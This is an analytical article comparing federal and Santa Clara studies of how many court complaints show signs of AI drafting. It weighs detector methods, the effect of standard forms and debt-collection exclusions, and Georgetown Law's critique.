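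They don't report separate rates for the two groups or for different case types. Even if they did, 36 flagged complaints spread over dozens of case codes would reveal very little about any one code.

### How much difference do standard forms make?

*The New Pro Se* examines 12,842 federal complaints filed by self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights or "other statutory" cases from fiscal years 2018 to 2025. Some plaintiffs filled in a court's standard form, while others wrote their complaints without one.

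Instead of a commercial detector, the study uses three measures of the text:

- **Sentence length.** AI text tends to have sentences of more even length.
- **Marker words.** Some words turn up unusually often in AI writing, and the study counts how densely a complaint uses them.
- **Variety of vocabulary.** The study slides a window of, for example, 50 words through the text and calculates the average share of different words in it. AI text tends to score higher.

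The study ranks each complaint on each measure, with a higher rank meaning more like AI. It flags complaints with a combined score above 2.25, which corresponds to an average rank at the 75th percentile. If the ranks run from 0 to 1 and the study adds them up, as that cutoff implies, a complaint with ranks of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.80 would score 2.30 and be flagged.

Some people naturally write this way, so a few complaints from before ChatGPT also exceed the cutoff. The study subtracts their share from the later share to get a net increase:

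| Complaints | Net increase in flagged share |
|---|---|
| Standard forms only | 4.3% |
| All complaints | 9.8% |
| Without standard forms | 13.9% |

These percentages are best read as percentage points. The 13.9% figure means that, of every 100 freely written complaints filed after ChatGPT's release, about 14 more exceeded the cutoff than the earlier rate would predict.

Leaving out the forms raised the result by about four points, a relative increase of roughly 40%. The result for all complaints is approximately a weighted average of the results for form and non-form complaints, which implies that about 43% of the complaints were on forms.

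The size of the increase also depends on the cutoff. For freely written complaints, it is 15.4 points with a cutoff of 2.00 and 10.3 points with a cutoff of 2.50. That range is much narrower than the 10% to 98% that Stanford HAI reports for one detector in Santa Clara, but the study tried only three cutoffs and used the same three measures each time.

A more convincing check is whether the three signs appear together. If they were unrelated, about 1.6% of complaints from before ChatGPT would rank in the top quarter on all three, but 2.1% did. Among later complaints, the figure was 8.3%, or 2.6 times what chance would predict. A general change in legal style could make each sign more common, but it is harder to see why it would make them cluster in the same complaints.

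### Are court forms like debt-collection templates?

The results for forms support one argument for excluding debt collection, which is that documents with a lot of fixed wording show fewer signs of AI. They also show that such an exclusion can substantially change a headline number.

As a rough illustration, suppose debt complaints were flagged less often than other complaints, by the same ratio as forms compared with free writing in the federal study. If 35% of other complaints were flagged, about 11% of debt complaints would be. If debt cases made up 40% of all complaints, the overall share would be about 25%.

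That could easily be wrong, because federal court forms differ from debt templates. Courts issue the federal forms, and thousands of different people fill them in, often with their own account of what happened. Debt templates may leave room for little more than names, dates and amounts. The law firms that own them can also have a chatbot rewrite them, while plaintiffs can't rewrite a court form.

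*The New Pro Se* also can't show how much of the gap between forms and free writing comes from how people use AI. Someone filling in a form may ask a chatbot for advice and then type short answers, or may paste in AI text that the three measures partly miss because of the form's own wording. The same uncertainty would apply if a low share of debt complaints were flagged.

Still, the study has an advantage over Stanford's. It separates complaints by document type rather than by the subject of the lawsuit, and it publishes results with and without the forms. Stanford could do the same with templates in every type of case, including evictions.

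### What else did the flagged complaints have in common?

Among freely written complaints filed after ChatGPT's release, flagged ones had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 for the others. This slightly eases the worry about calibrating Stanford's method on briefs, since AI-assisted complaints may read more like briefs than traditional ones do. But among complaints on standard forms, flagged ones had fewer citations.

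The extra citations don't seem to have helped. Among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others, and the flagged group didn't win more often. That doesn't show that AI made the complaints worse, because people who file with AI may have weaker cases to begin with. Flagged complaints also came from apparent first-time filers more often (79.4% compared with 70.2%).

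Flagged complaints were also relatively rare in the Ninth Circuit, the group of western federal courts that includes California's. The study flagged 14.9% of freely written complaints there, compared with 33.3% in the Tenth Circuit, which includes Colorado and Utah. The Ninth Circuit figure is far below the 72% Stanford found for self-represented plaintiffs in Santa Clara in 2026, but it covers late 2022 to 2025, when AI use was lower. It is much closer to Santa Clara's 19% for 2024.

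### Did the detector work on legal writing?

Georgetown Law published a critique of both the detector and the conclusions in Shah and Levy's paper. One objection is that Shah and Levy rely on a single study of Pangram's accuracy, which didn't test the detector on legal text.

The criticism of the citation is fair, but Shah and Levy did in effect test Pangram on legal text. They ran it on 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, nearly all from before ChatGPT, and it flagged one. The false-positive rate on complaints like these is therefore almost certainly below 1%, too low to explain a share of 18%.

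The old complaints don't show how much AI text Pangram misses. Stanford's calibration provides some evidence of this because PhantomDocket includes real filings that AI almost certainly helped write. Stanford HAI found that detectors failed or needed extensive tuning, which supports Georgetown Law's general warning about using them on unfamiliar kinds of writing.

The calibration doesn't settle the critique's objections about edited text and non-native English speakers.

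Georgetown Law wrongly describes the 1,600 documents as filings by self-represented litigants. The 18% should be compared with Santa Clara's figure for all filers, not its 72% for self-represented plaintiffs.

### Could something other than AI explain the rise?

Georgetown Law also argues that Shah and Levy neglect other reasons people sue without lawyers, especially money. It points out that people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford a lawyer. American household debt had reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025.

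Hardship explains a rise in defendants without lawyers better than a rise in plaintiffs without them, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. Hardship could still produce more plaintiffs, such as workers who have lost their jobs or homeowners trying to stop a foreclosure. But *The New Pro Se* found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs who had their filing fees waived because they couldn't afford them fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. If poverty were the main cause, that share would more likely have risen.

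The critique has a stronger point about earlier recessions. According to the critique, Shah and Levy's own data show self-represented filings growing by 42% between 2008 and 2012, from 10% to 14% of federal cases. If so, the share had already risen by several percentage points without chatbots, and was less stable over the long run than it sounds. A count in MLex shows growth of only about 13% from 2007 to 2013, so the measured growth depends heavily on the years and database used.

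Politics, as well as AI, may be increasing the number of consumer credit cases. Georgetown Law notes that the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or scaled back 42 enforcement actions by October 2025, which could leave more consumers to sue on their own. But this can't explain the rise in fiscal year 2024, which ended before the change of administration.

Shah and Levy say they can't prove AI caused the increase. They show that the increase happened in nearly every state, which makes a local cause unlikely. But the economy and federal policy are national, so the geographic pattern doesn't help distinguish their effects from AI's.

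Stanford's calibration doesn't resolve this objection, because a better detector can show that more complaints contain AI text but not why people filed them. The objection applies to any claim that AI is flooding the courts, but not to "more than a third" as a measure of AI use in drafting.

### Does repeating the method in state courts mislead?

Georgetown Law warned that using Shah and Levy's method on state courts would misidentify who is filing and why. Stanford's study avoids part of this problem by reporting results for lawyers and self-represented plaintiffs separately. About one-third of lawyers' complaints in Santa Clara showed signs of AI use, so the results don't support blaming people without lawyers for AI use in the courts.

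Stanford's headline figure excludes debt collection lawsuits. Georgetown Law is particularly concerned about companies using AI to file these lawsuits in bulk, and it says other studies have found evidence of corporate AI use in state courts.

### Why can't 18% be compared with "more than a third"?

The studies differ in almost every respect that affects a percentage.

| | Shah and Levy | *The New Pro Se* | Stanford HAI |
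|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Federal | Federal | Santa Clara, for the headline figure |
| Filers | Lawyers and self-represented plaintiffs | Self-represented plaintiffs | Lawyers and self-represented plaintiffs |
| Left out | Prisoners' cases | Most case types; forms, for the higher result | Debt-collection cases |
| Detection | Pangram, any positive probability | Three text measures, minus the earlier rate | Detectors calibrated on known filings |
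| Result | 18% in early 2026 | 9.8 points with forms, 13.9 without | More than a third in 2026 |

The detection method may matter most. Shah and Levy report the share of complaints that Pangram flagged, without correcting for AI text that Pangram missed. If Pangram caught only half of the AI-assisted complaints and wrongly flagged almost none, the true federal share would be about 36%, close to Stanford's estimate. This detection rate is hypothetical, but the two results could reflect the same level of AI use.

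The mix of filers probably isn't the main reason for the difference. The federal sample has too few self-represented plaintiffs, but even lawyers in Santa Clara had a rate of about one-third. Timing may explain some of it, since AI use was rising quickly and the federal sample covers only early 2026.

Leaving out debt collection makes the comparison between federal courts and Santa Clara fairer. Federal courts hear so few debt collection cases that removing them would hardly change the federal figure of 18%, but including them could lower the Santa Clara figure to well below a third. Running Stanford's calibrated method on Shah and Levy's 200 complaints from 2026 would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the detector.
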